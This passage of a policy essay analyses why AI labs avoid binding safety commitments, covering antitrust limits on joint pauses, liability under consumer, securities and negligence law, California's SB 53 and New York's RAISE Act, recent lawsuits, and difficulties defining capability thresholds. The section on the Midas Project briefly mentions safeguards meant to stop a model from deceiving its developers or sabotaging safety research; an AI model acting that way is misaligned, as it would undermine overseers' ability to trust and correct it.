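The version with a shared auditor is meant to avoid this. Each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside body, which runs the evaluations and triggers the pauses, and no contract links Lab A to Lab B. Felstead considers it more defensible than a formal agreement. But if the contracts make Lab B stop when Lab A fails, one company's failure still restricts another's output, and Lab B would be very unlikely to sign unless it knew that Lab A had signed too. American courts call this pattern a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld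 a finding that Apple had organised such a conspiracy among e-book publishers with which it had signed separate contracts. The auditor's contracts would be much safer legally if each lab had to stop only for its own failures, but then they would no longer coordinate the labs' pauses.

Felstead's most important point is that the features that make a pause work also prove that there was an agreement. The table shows how for each of the four features he lists.

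| Feature | Why a pause needs it | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to stop | A lab that expects its rivals to carry on will carry on too | Direct proof of an agreement |
| Duty to notify | Rivals cannot respond to a danger they have not heard about | Proof that competitors exchange information about unreleased products |
| Verification | Each lab needs assurance that the others have stopped | Proof that the labs police one another's output, as cartels do |
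| Consequences for defection | They remove the gain from racing | Proof that each lab gave up its freedom to compete |

This is a problem for the labs because, in the two-lab example with the smaller loss, only an enforced agreement could stop them from racing. A vague understanding with no penalties would be harder to challenge in court but unlikely to hold.

OpenAI's charter may raise the same problem. In it, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that a bare promise to stop competing might count as a unilateral act. But assisting the project would presumably require the other company's consent, and the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. Carrying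 out the clause could therefore mean agreeing with a competitor to restrict output. The clause is too vague for anyone to say when it would apply, so both the promise and the legal risk are largely theoretical for now.

### The dispute of 2026

The question became practical in June 2026, when Anthropic's in-house institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that it expected to do so itself if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. A credible pause would also have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. These requirements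 are sensible, but they resemble the terms of a contract among competitors, and Felstead warned that Anthropic's own lawyers might have good reason to advise against such an agreement.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) made the request more concrete in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first step of his plan is to admit embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei said the government need not take part in the discussions but would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". An antitrust waiver lets rivals cooperate in a stated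 way without antitrust liability.

A waiver that covers only conversations would not be enough for Amodei's second step, because labs would still need permission to adopt the speed limit they had discussed. Amodei may have meant for the talks to come first, or he may have expected the government to impose whatever limits the companies worked out.

The other chief executives replied the same day. Musk posted "Dario is right". Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Altman also welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI could start without waiting for new laws or an antitrust exemption.

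Altman was probably talking about something different from Amodei, so his reply doesn't show that OpenAI saw no legal obstacle to a joint slowdown. OpenAI can admit evaluators to its own offices without anyone's permission, but it can't set a common pace with Anthropic that way. On that reading, the two men agreed about the law, and Altman's reply means that antitrust is no excuse for delaying anything a lab can do by itself.

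Companies also made a larger request than Amodei's. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let AI companies coordinate a slowdown. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" refers to the suspicion that established companies want protection from newer ones.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

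On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent a nationwide class of paying users. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through Amodei's essay of 12 September and the public replies that day. They also allege that coordination began to take shape months earlier (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*).

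The plaintiffs argue that people who pay for an AI subscription expect the models to improve, that competition makes them improve faster, and that an agreement to improve them more slowly therefore makes each subscription worth less. Huamani quotes them as saying that an agreement that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among for-profit companies control its safety.

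The plaintiffs' legal theory is conventional, and a signed agreement to slow down would fit it well, but they would have difficulty proving that the companies made any agreement. Publicly posting that a rival is right is some evidence of a shared aim, but a court may well want more, such as private communications or an exchange of promises between the companies. Altman's specific promise concerned evaluators, whose presence doesn't by itself reduce any company's output. The plaintiffs would also have to show what they lost. The supposed agreement was six days old when they sued, and it would be hard to identify a better model that they would otherwise have had.

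The case appears to be at an early stage, with no ruling reported by early December. Even a weak suit gives the antitrust argument some support. Talk of a joint slowdown brought litigation within a week, as a general counsel might have warned, and four companies now have to defend themselves over an essay and a handful of replies.

### The bill that would permit a joint delay

Two senators had written an exemption before Amodei asked for his waiver. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July. It would allow two or more companies to "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay or limit the release, development or training of AI, if their only purpose was to reduce certain security risks. These risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control over a system, and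 self-improvement that creates a substantial risk of such outcomes.

The companies would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval. The notice would be confidential, so the public might never learn that the labs had agreed to a pause or why.

The bill gives less protection than the word "exemption" suggests. A company that relied on it would have to prove in court that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its action had any other purpose. That could be hard, since a lab that is behind schedule or short of chips benefits commercially when everyone stops, and a plaintiff would look for emails in which its staff said so. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction by showing that the delay was reasonably likely to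 increase the covered risks overall, for example by letting a less careful developer catch up. So the labs might win the case and still go through much of the litigation their lawyers fear.

The clause became broader during the summer. In June, Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have exempted only the exchange of "information or assistance" for the purpose of coordinating a delay. The *Congressional Record* (2026) for 13 July prints similar wording in an amendment that Schiff and Banks proposed to the annual defence bill. Ten days later, their separate bill covered agreements to delay as well. This matters because information about a delay is of limited use to labs that aren't allowed to agree to one. The final text excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts from its permission to share information, but it doesn't repeat this exclusion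 in the clause on delays. Labs could perhaps defend a boycott of a careless rival as a safety measure, though they could hardly defend price-fixing that way.

The sponsors have said little about slowing down. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, presents the bill mainly as a defence against distillation, in which a foreign company cheaply copies a model by training on its answers. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, emphasises Chinese espionage. An article in Just Security, a site on law and national security, defended addressing distillation and the pressure to release models quickly together, arguing that both are collective-action problems that a firm legal basis for collaboration would ease.

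Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, before Amodei's essay made the subject contentious. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists introduction as the only action so far on the separate bill.

Other senators reject an exemption entirely. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said at a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to give one to such powerful companies, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request "a ruse", though they too proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington takes the lead. These critics are right to worry about breadth, since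 a company might need legal protection to discuss a model's failed biological-weapons test but doesn't need it to discuss its release calendar. The bill tries to separate those subjects by requiring an exclusive safety purpose, but a joint pause would itself be an agreement about release calendars.

### Guidance without an exemption

Most of the contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey opposed a statutory exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One said industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought existing law was adequate but had little confidence in today's agencies. The contributor who raised *Professional Engineers* preferred guidance to an exemption partly because outdated guidance is easier to amend or withdraw. The Chamber did not name the contributors, so the survey is useful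 mainly for their arguments.

The most specific form of guidance is a business review letter. Companies describe a proposed arrangement to the Justice Department before they begin, and the Department replies with its view of how antitrust law applies and whether it currently intends to sue. The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces antitrust law, can issue a similar advisory opinion. The procedure can be slow, but in March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days.

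A favourable letter would help a cautious lab considerably by reducing the risk of a federal case and giving the lab some evidence of good faith. But it would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so the four subscribers could have sued anyway.

Broader guidance may also be coming. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, calling them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented from that decision, now chairs the Commission. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry on the subject, and Felstead reports that several submissions asked them to protect safety collaboration among AI labs. He wants the agencies to state in new guidelines when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. That would help the labs with federal enforcers, but courts could still disagree.

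Existing statutes offer partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual loss, which in the example above would mean $120 million instead of $360 million. But Felstead notes that the Act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. He suggests amending it to allow restrictions linked to specific dangers, under a transparent and time-limited process. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, on which Schiff and Banks modelled their bill, exempts sharing information about cyber threats but not pauses.

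Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, an older law, comes closer to what Amodei asked for. It lets the federal government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Lawyers could dispute whether an AI slowdown counts as national defence, and the administration would have to want a slowdown. President Trump dismissed the calls for regulation that followed Amodei's essay.

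An American waiver would not help the labs in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that limit production or "technical development", and a joint pause fits that description fairly well. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The treaty does allow agreements that promote technical or economic progress and benefit consumers, if they restrict competition no more than necessary and leave enough of it in place. Companies must judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies. As Constantin explains, the Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and since then it has created only one soft safe harbour for standards among competitors, which covers sustainability. A lab can still ask the Commission for informal guidance on a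 new question, but that would give it much less protection than a waiver.

### What antitrust law obstructs and what it leaves open

The table applies Section 1 to the kinds of promises outside groups have asked for. The judgements are rough because no court has ruled on a pause in AI development and small changes in a promise's wording could change the answer.

| Commitment | Agreement among rivals? | Likely position |
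|---|---|---|
| One lab promises to pause at a threshold or to admit outside evaluators | No | Open |
| One lab promises to pause if named rivals verifiably do the same | Not at first, but a rival's acceptance could create one | Uncertain |
| Labs share test methods or reports of safety incidents | Yes | Usually the rule of reason, and probably lawful with care |
| Labs use the same auditor, and each stops only for its own failures | Probably not | Mostly open |
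| Labs use the same auditor, and one lab's failure stops the others | Probably | Serious risk |
| Labs agree on a joint pause or speed limit | Yes | Highest risk, possibly per se illegal |
| Labs jointly ask Congress for a mandatory pause | Yes, but the law protects joint petitioning | Open |
| Each lab obeys a statute that requires a pause | No | Open |

Antitrust law does little to explain why labs refuse unilateral commitments, because a lab can make them without consulting a competitor. It can set a fixed threshold, give an outside body power over its own releases, or put either promise in its charter. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 needed no antitrust waiver if Anthropic decided on it alone. Competition may be a good reason for a lab to refuse such promises, but that is a separate argument and needs its own evidence.

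The antitrust argument most weakens the case for conditional commitments, in which a lab promises to stop if everyone else does. These commitments are the natural answer to the competition argument because a lab risks little by making them. But a public offer to stop on those terms closely resembles an invitation to agree, and a rival that accepts it may turn it into an illegal agreement. Anthropic's June statement comes close to such an offer, though Anthropic said only what it expected to do and left out almost all the terms. A lab could lower the legal risk by making its commitment conditional on a government's finding that rivals are safe, or on a law that binds them, instead of on a competitor's promise.

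The antitrust argument is less convincing when applied to cooperation short of a pause. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and Felstead suggests that they may have kept to publicly released models for fear of antitrust scrutiny. Testing unreleased models carries more antitrust risk because it reveals what a rival is about to sell. But the labs could reduce that risk by using an outside tester who reports only on safety, and a business review letter would suit an arrangement this specific.

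Antitrust law is clearest about government action. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, a lab that stopped would be complying with the law, not conspiring with its rivals. The labs may also lobby together for such a statute, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust liability since 1961, even when the lobbyists want less competition. A lab that says antitrust law alone keeps it from signing a joint pause therefore has no antitrust reason to oppose a statute that would impose one.

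## The liability argument: a fixed promise can be used in court

Antitrust law doesn't stop a lab from making a binding commitment on its own. The lab's lawyers may still object, because once the lab has said exactly what it will do, anyone who can show that it did something else may have grounds to sue.

The liability argument makes more sense as an objection to who can enforce a commitment than to enforcement itself, since a promise that nobody could enforce would not be binding. A lab that signs a contract with an evaluator knows who can sue and has some idea of the cost. If it makes the same promise to the public, then regulators, customers, shareholders and injured strangers may all be able to use it against the lab, under different rules and usually after something has gone wrong.

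### Deceiving customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and only the Commission can enforce it. The Commission has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that mattered to the customer's choice, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. For more than twenty years the Commission has used Section 5 against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and a safety framework is a similar document.

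The FTC usually responds to a company's first breach with an order to change its conduct, not a fine. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court barred the agency from using its main method of recovering money in federal court. Disobeying an order is much more expensive, with penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order about its privacy promises.

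States have their own consumer laws, which attorneys general enforce and customers can often sue under. Some triple a customer's damages, as antitrust law does. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property, and can win only an injunction and their money back.

The Florida Department of Legal Affairs is already using this route. It has sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive practices law, alleging that the company knew ChatGPT was dangerous, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) listed the suit among that spring's developments.

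A case about a broken safety framework would be harder to win because few subscribers have read one. A hospital or bank that chose a lab because of its safety promises would be a more convincing victim.

### Misleading investors

Under Rule 10b-5, the general federal ban on securities fraud, investors can sue over a misleading statement in connection with any purchase or sale of shares, including shares in a private company. They must prove that the statement was material, that the company made it knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also sue, and it doesn't have to prove reliance or loss.

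Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter. It applies to the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public. Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering need only show that the statement contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact it needed to include. They usually don't have to prove intent or reliance. They can recover up to the difference between the offering price and the shares' later value, less any part of the fall the company can show had another cause.

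Anthropic now faces this exposure. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. If a misstatement about safeguards caused the shares to fall 10% below the offering price, buyers would lose $8.30 a share, or about $8.1 billion if they all still held their shares and claimed. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, raised $75 billion in June. OpenAI is at an earlier stage and has filed confidentially for an offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

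A share offering therefore increases a lab's legal risk considerably, but it does not turn every broken promise into a securities claim. Liability under Section 11 depends on whether the registration statement was accurate when it took effect. If a lab honestly described its safety policy and broke it a year later, buyers in the offering would have no claim under that section. They might have one if the lab was already ignoring the policy when the statement took effect. In 1995 Congress gave listed companies some protection for statements about their future plans, provided they include meaningful warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings. Setting out safety plans in an IPO prospectus is therefore riskier than doing so in a later report to shareholders.

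Labs respond to this risk by warning investors about nearly everything. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. The risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the possibility that Anthropic will become less able to measure how well aligned its models are. Investors can't easily sue over a danger the company disclosed. But a company can still mislead them by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 the federal appeals court for California and other western states let shareholders sue Facebook over a warning of that kind.

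The same warnings can help plaintiffs who were never investors. The State of AI, a small news site, argued that a frank prospectus gives every plaintiff's lawyer a filed admission that the product may be catastrophically dangerous, while an evasive one has drawbacks too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had leaned towards evasion, "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

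### Negligence

People harmed by a model, or their families, can sue the lab for negligence. They have to prove that the lab owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. If they win, they can recover their losses, plus punitive damages if the lab consciously ignored a serious danger.

In a young industry, a jury has few established practices to measure a lab against, so it can use the lab's own policy instead. If a lab has written that models of a certain ability need a certain safeguard, a plaintiff can argue that the lab itself thought the safeguard necessary and feasible. American courts generally admit such policies as evidence but don't treat them as the legal standard, partly because that would punish companies for aiming higher than the law requires. Whether a lab followed its own policy therefore doesn't settle whether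 it was negligent. A few states, including Virginia, have traditionally excluded such policies from evidence.

A promise can also create a duty the lab would not otherwise have. Under a long-standing rule, someone who undertakes to protect others may be liable for doing so carelessly if those people relied on the protection. If a lab promised to block a certain kind of cyberattack, and a hospital dropped its own precautions as a result, the hospital might be able to sue under this rule.

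Plaintiffs don't need a formal policy to show what a lab knew. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a user whose mental state deteriorated while he used OpenAI's GPT-4o. To show that OpenAI knew the product was dangerous, his lawyers cite a warning from its safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

### Laws that make a lab follow its own framework

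In these three areas, a court has to apply general law to a safety promise. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with such promises directly. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. A developer counts as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

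The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and can change it at any time, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

The section also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks either. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

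That exception covers only the ban on false statements. If a lab honestly misreads its own framework and releases a model without a safeguard the framework requires, it may escape the charge of misleading the public, but it has still failed to comply.

The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, as the law firm Steptoe explains, and doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. Members of the public can't sue for these penalties. Employees can sue their company if it retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

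New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, also requires large developers to establish and publish safety protocols. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final amendment brought the Act's coverage and penalties much closer to those of California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

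| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developers | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Maximum in earlier text | $10 million | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones |

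### The Midas Project's allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the company's first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

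OpenAI denied breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

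The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have settled what the wording meant before the release. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy when an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and the judgement of its experts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

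If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI's good faith would not excuse the missing safeguards, though it might excuse what the company said about them. If OpenAI's reading is right, there was no breach. Either way, the Midas Project could make the accusation only because OpenAI had written down a level and tied safeguards to it. A lawyer revising the framework afterwards would have reason to make the next version clearer or, more easily, vaguer.

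### One promise in two wordings

Imagine a lab tests a new model and finds that its hacking ability is above level X. The lab releases the model even though safeguard Y, a filter that blocks help with attacks on hospital systems, isn't ready. Two months later, a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. Patients suffer, and the lab's shares fall when the cause becomes public.

The table compares the lab's position under two wordings, "we will not deploy above level X without safeguard Y" and "we aim to apply appropriate safeguards".

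| Route | Precise promise | Vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The lab's conduct contradicts its words from the day of release, but the regulator must show that customers would have cared | The regulator must show that the lab did nothing it could honestly call appropriate |
| Investors | A strong claim if the lab repeated the promise to investors when it knew it would release without Y | A weak claim, because courts often treat such phrases as too general for investors to rely on |
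| Negligence | Evidence that the lab thought Y necessary, though patients must still prove that Y would have stopped the attack | Patients need experts or internal emails to show what a careful lab would have done |
| SB 53 | A breach on the day of release, before any harm, if the promise is in the lab's framework | Very hard to breach |

Precise wording helps a plaintiff under every legal theory, but it matters least in negligence. The patients' hardest task is to prove that the filter would have stopped this particular criminal, who might have got around it or used another lab's model, and the lab's promise does not help them prove this. If the lab's engineers had asked for the filter and managers had overruled them, emails about the decision could be as damaging as any published policy.

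Under SB 53, by contrast, whether the release breaks the law depends on the wording. It does under the first sentence and probably doesn't under the second, although the hospital's patients face the same danger either way.

### How to stop rewarding vague drafting

SB 53 requires a lab to follow its framework but sets few requirements for how demanding the framework must be. A lab must describe how it defines its thresholds, but it does not have to set them low or attach strong safeguards to them.

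Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that it will want to release a model before safeguard Y is ready, and that the penalty would be the full $1 million. The precise promise has an expected penalty of $200,000, while the vague one has an expected penalty of about zero. $200,000 is very little money for a frontier lab, but everyone who reviews the draft for legal risk will push toward the vague promise, and the lab gets no legal credit for making the more useful one.

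Anthropic handles this by keeping two documents. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as its framework for complying with SB 53 and other regulation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy "remains our voluntary safety policy" and may go beyond what the law requires.

There is a reasonable case for this, because Anthropic would probably publish fewer ambitions in its voluntary policy if every one became a legal duty. But it also means that Anthropic's most closely watched promises are not in the document it has offered the state for enforcement. The law still covers those promises in part, because it bans misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The Attorney General could bring a case if Anthropic falsely said it was following its voluntary policy, but it would be harder to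 bring one just because Anthropic had departed from the policy.

A minimum content rule would lead the lab's lawyers to prefer precise wording. It might read (the wording is invented): "For each capability threshold, the framework shall state the test result that shows a model has crossed it, the safeguards that must be in place before release, and the officer who certifies them." Writing "we aim to apply appropriate safeguards" instead would itself violate the rule. In the example, the vague wording would cost the lab $1 million with certainty, while the precise wording would have an expected cost of $200,000.

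Labs could still choose precise thresholds that no model is likely to reach, so a regulator would also need the power to reject a framework. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements would partly meet this need. Pozza and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act gives a new state office authority to make rules, though the office would need a basis in the statute for a rule this demanding. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta refused to sign, already calls for much of this detail.

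### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The four advocacy groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, Associated Press, 2026). Claims Journal also covered the suit in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

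Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and draws heavily on the companies' own words. It cites Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". It also quotes a version of Anthropic's registration statement, filed only two days earlier, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

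Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the next day that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. As private parties, the plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, and advocacy groups would probably have to point to resources they diverted to the problem. They also need a judge willing to halt an industry while Congress is debating how to regulate it. The statements the plaintiffs quote are good evidence that the executives take the danger seriously, but a company doesn't break the law merely by believing that its product is dangerous.

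The suit gives the liability argument limited support, because the executives' quoted statements are warnings that a company could have made without ever promising anything. The suit might scare labs into no longer talking about catastrophe, which would be a loss to the public, but it gives them little reason to refuse a capability threshold. A lab with strong safeguards in place would have a better defense in court.

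A suit in Hawaii is closer to what a cautious lawyer would fear. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff asks for a pause on OpenAI's products in the state until the company implements its published safety framework and restores an earlier commitment to devote 20 percent of its resources to safety research. The suit thus asks a court to enforce a promise that OpenAI dropped. It is unlikely to succeed, since courts rarely force a company to honour a public statement of policy for which it received nothing in return.

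### Is liability really the reason?

There is little evidence that liability drives the labs' decisions. Anthropic's stated legal worry is that an accident could cause too much harm to insure. That worry would be just as serious if the company had never published a safety policy. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it cited competition and ambiguous thresholds. OpenAI used ambiguity as a defence against the Midas Project's allegation, not as a reason to avoid precise promises.

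The idea that labs word their commitments loosely to avoid lawsuits is therefore mostly an inference from their incentives. It is plausible even without direct evidence, because companies rarely publish their lawyers' advice, and a lab that feared being sued over its promises would have good reason not to say so. But the same loose wording would also suit a lab that wanted to stay free to change its plans for commercial reasons. Drafts with the lawyers' comments would help settle the matter, though they are normally privileged.

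OpenAI's public position also suggests that it does not seriously fear SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill, now wanted the law to go further.

The penalties are too small to explain much of the labs' reluctance to make binding commitments. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, $1 million, is about eight minutes' revenue. If delaying a model cost Anthropic just 1% of its revenue, each day of delay would cost more than $1.8 million. A lab that cared only about money would sometimes do better to break its framework and pay the penalty. Several violations would cost more, and embarrassment would add to the loss, but the serious financial risk comes from lawsuits by investors and by the victims of a large disaster.

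Labs also can't escape that exposure by saying nothing or being vague. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. But a company selling shares to the public has to disclose material risks, a large developer in California has to publish a framework, and a jury may hold the lack of any safety policy against a lab. Vague statements can also mislead. A lab that says it applies "appropriate safeguards" when its managers know there are none risks liability under any of these laws.

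A precise policy can protect a lab that keeps it, because the lab can show a jury what it promised and that it delivered. A lab that can no longer keep a promise can usually withdraw it openly before acting differently, which SB 53 allows. This option removes most of the legal danger from voluntary commitments, though withdrawing a promise would not bring back customers who relied on it or satisfy a group that wants a commitment the lab can't withdraw.

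A lab's lawyers could reasonably ask that a binding commitment limit who can sue and for how much. A contract could name one enforcer and set a fixed payment for each breach, and a statute could protect a lab from punitive damages if an independent auditor had confirmed that it was following its framework. A lab worried mainly about unpredictable lawsuits should find these terms attractive. If it still refuses, it probably objects to the commitment's restrictions on its conduct.

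## The measurement argument: the science cannot yet support fixed limits

Even a contract with one enforcer and a fixed payment has to define what the lab must not do, and labs argue that nobody can yet define this well. When Anthropic dropped its pause promise in February 2026, it cited the ambiguity of its capability thresholds as well as competition. Nine months later, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about what unit to use for a limit.

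### Computing power, capability or probability of harm

Limits are easiest to set on a proxy, a quantity that tends to rise with danger but isn't dangerous in itself. The usual proxy is the computing power used in training. A lab knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, and an inspector could check the figure against records of chip use. California's SB 53, for example, treats a model as a frontier model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations.

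Training compute may be losing its connection with the danger it is used to estimate. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). If California's method of counting gives the same result, its definition misses several of the powerful models it was meant to capture.

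A capability limit is closer to what people fear. It might forbid the release of any model that gives a novice real help with making a biological weapon. To apply it, testers have to find out what a skilled and persistent user could get the model to do, not just how it responds to a straightforward request. They also need to know how far a novice would get with only a search engine and textbooks, because the model's contribution is whatever it adds beyond that.

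A limit on the probability of harm addresses the danger directly. It might forbid a release if the chance of a thousand deaths is above one in 10,000 per year. But estimating that chance requires knowing how many people would attempt an attack, how often the safeguards would fail to stop them, and how many more would succeed with the model's help. If each of these three figures is uncertain by a factor of ten, their product is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, and a lab could put itself on either side of most limits by choosing its assumptions.

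*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, recommends that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then make its day-to-day decisions mostly by testing for those capabilities. This is sensible, though the first step still involves guesswork.

### Why Anthropic found its thresholds ambiguous

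In 2023 Anthropic hoped that everyone would be able to see when a model had crossed a threshold, and that this would help persuade other labs and governments to act. The company wrote in its post announcing version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy that this had not happened. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it often couldn't tell whether they had passed them.

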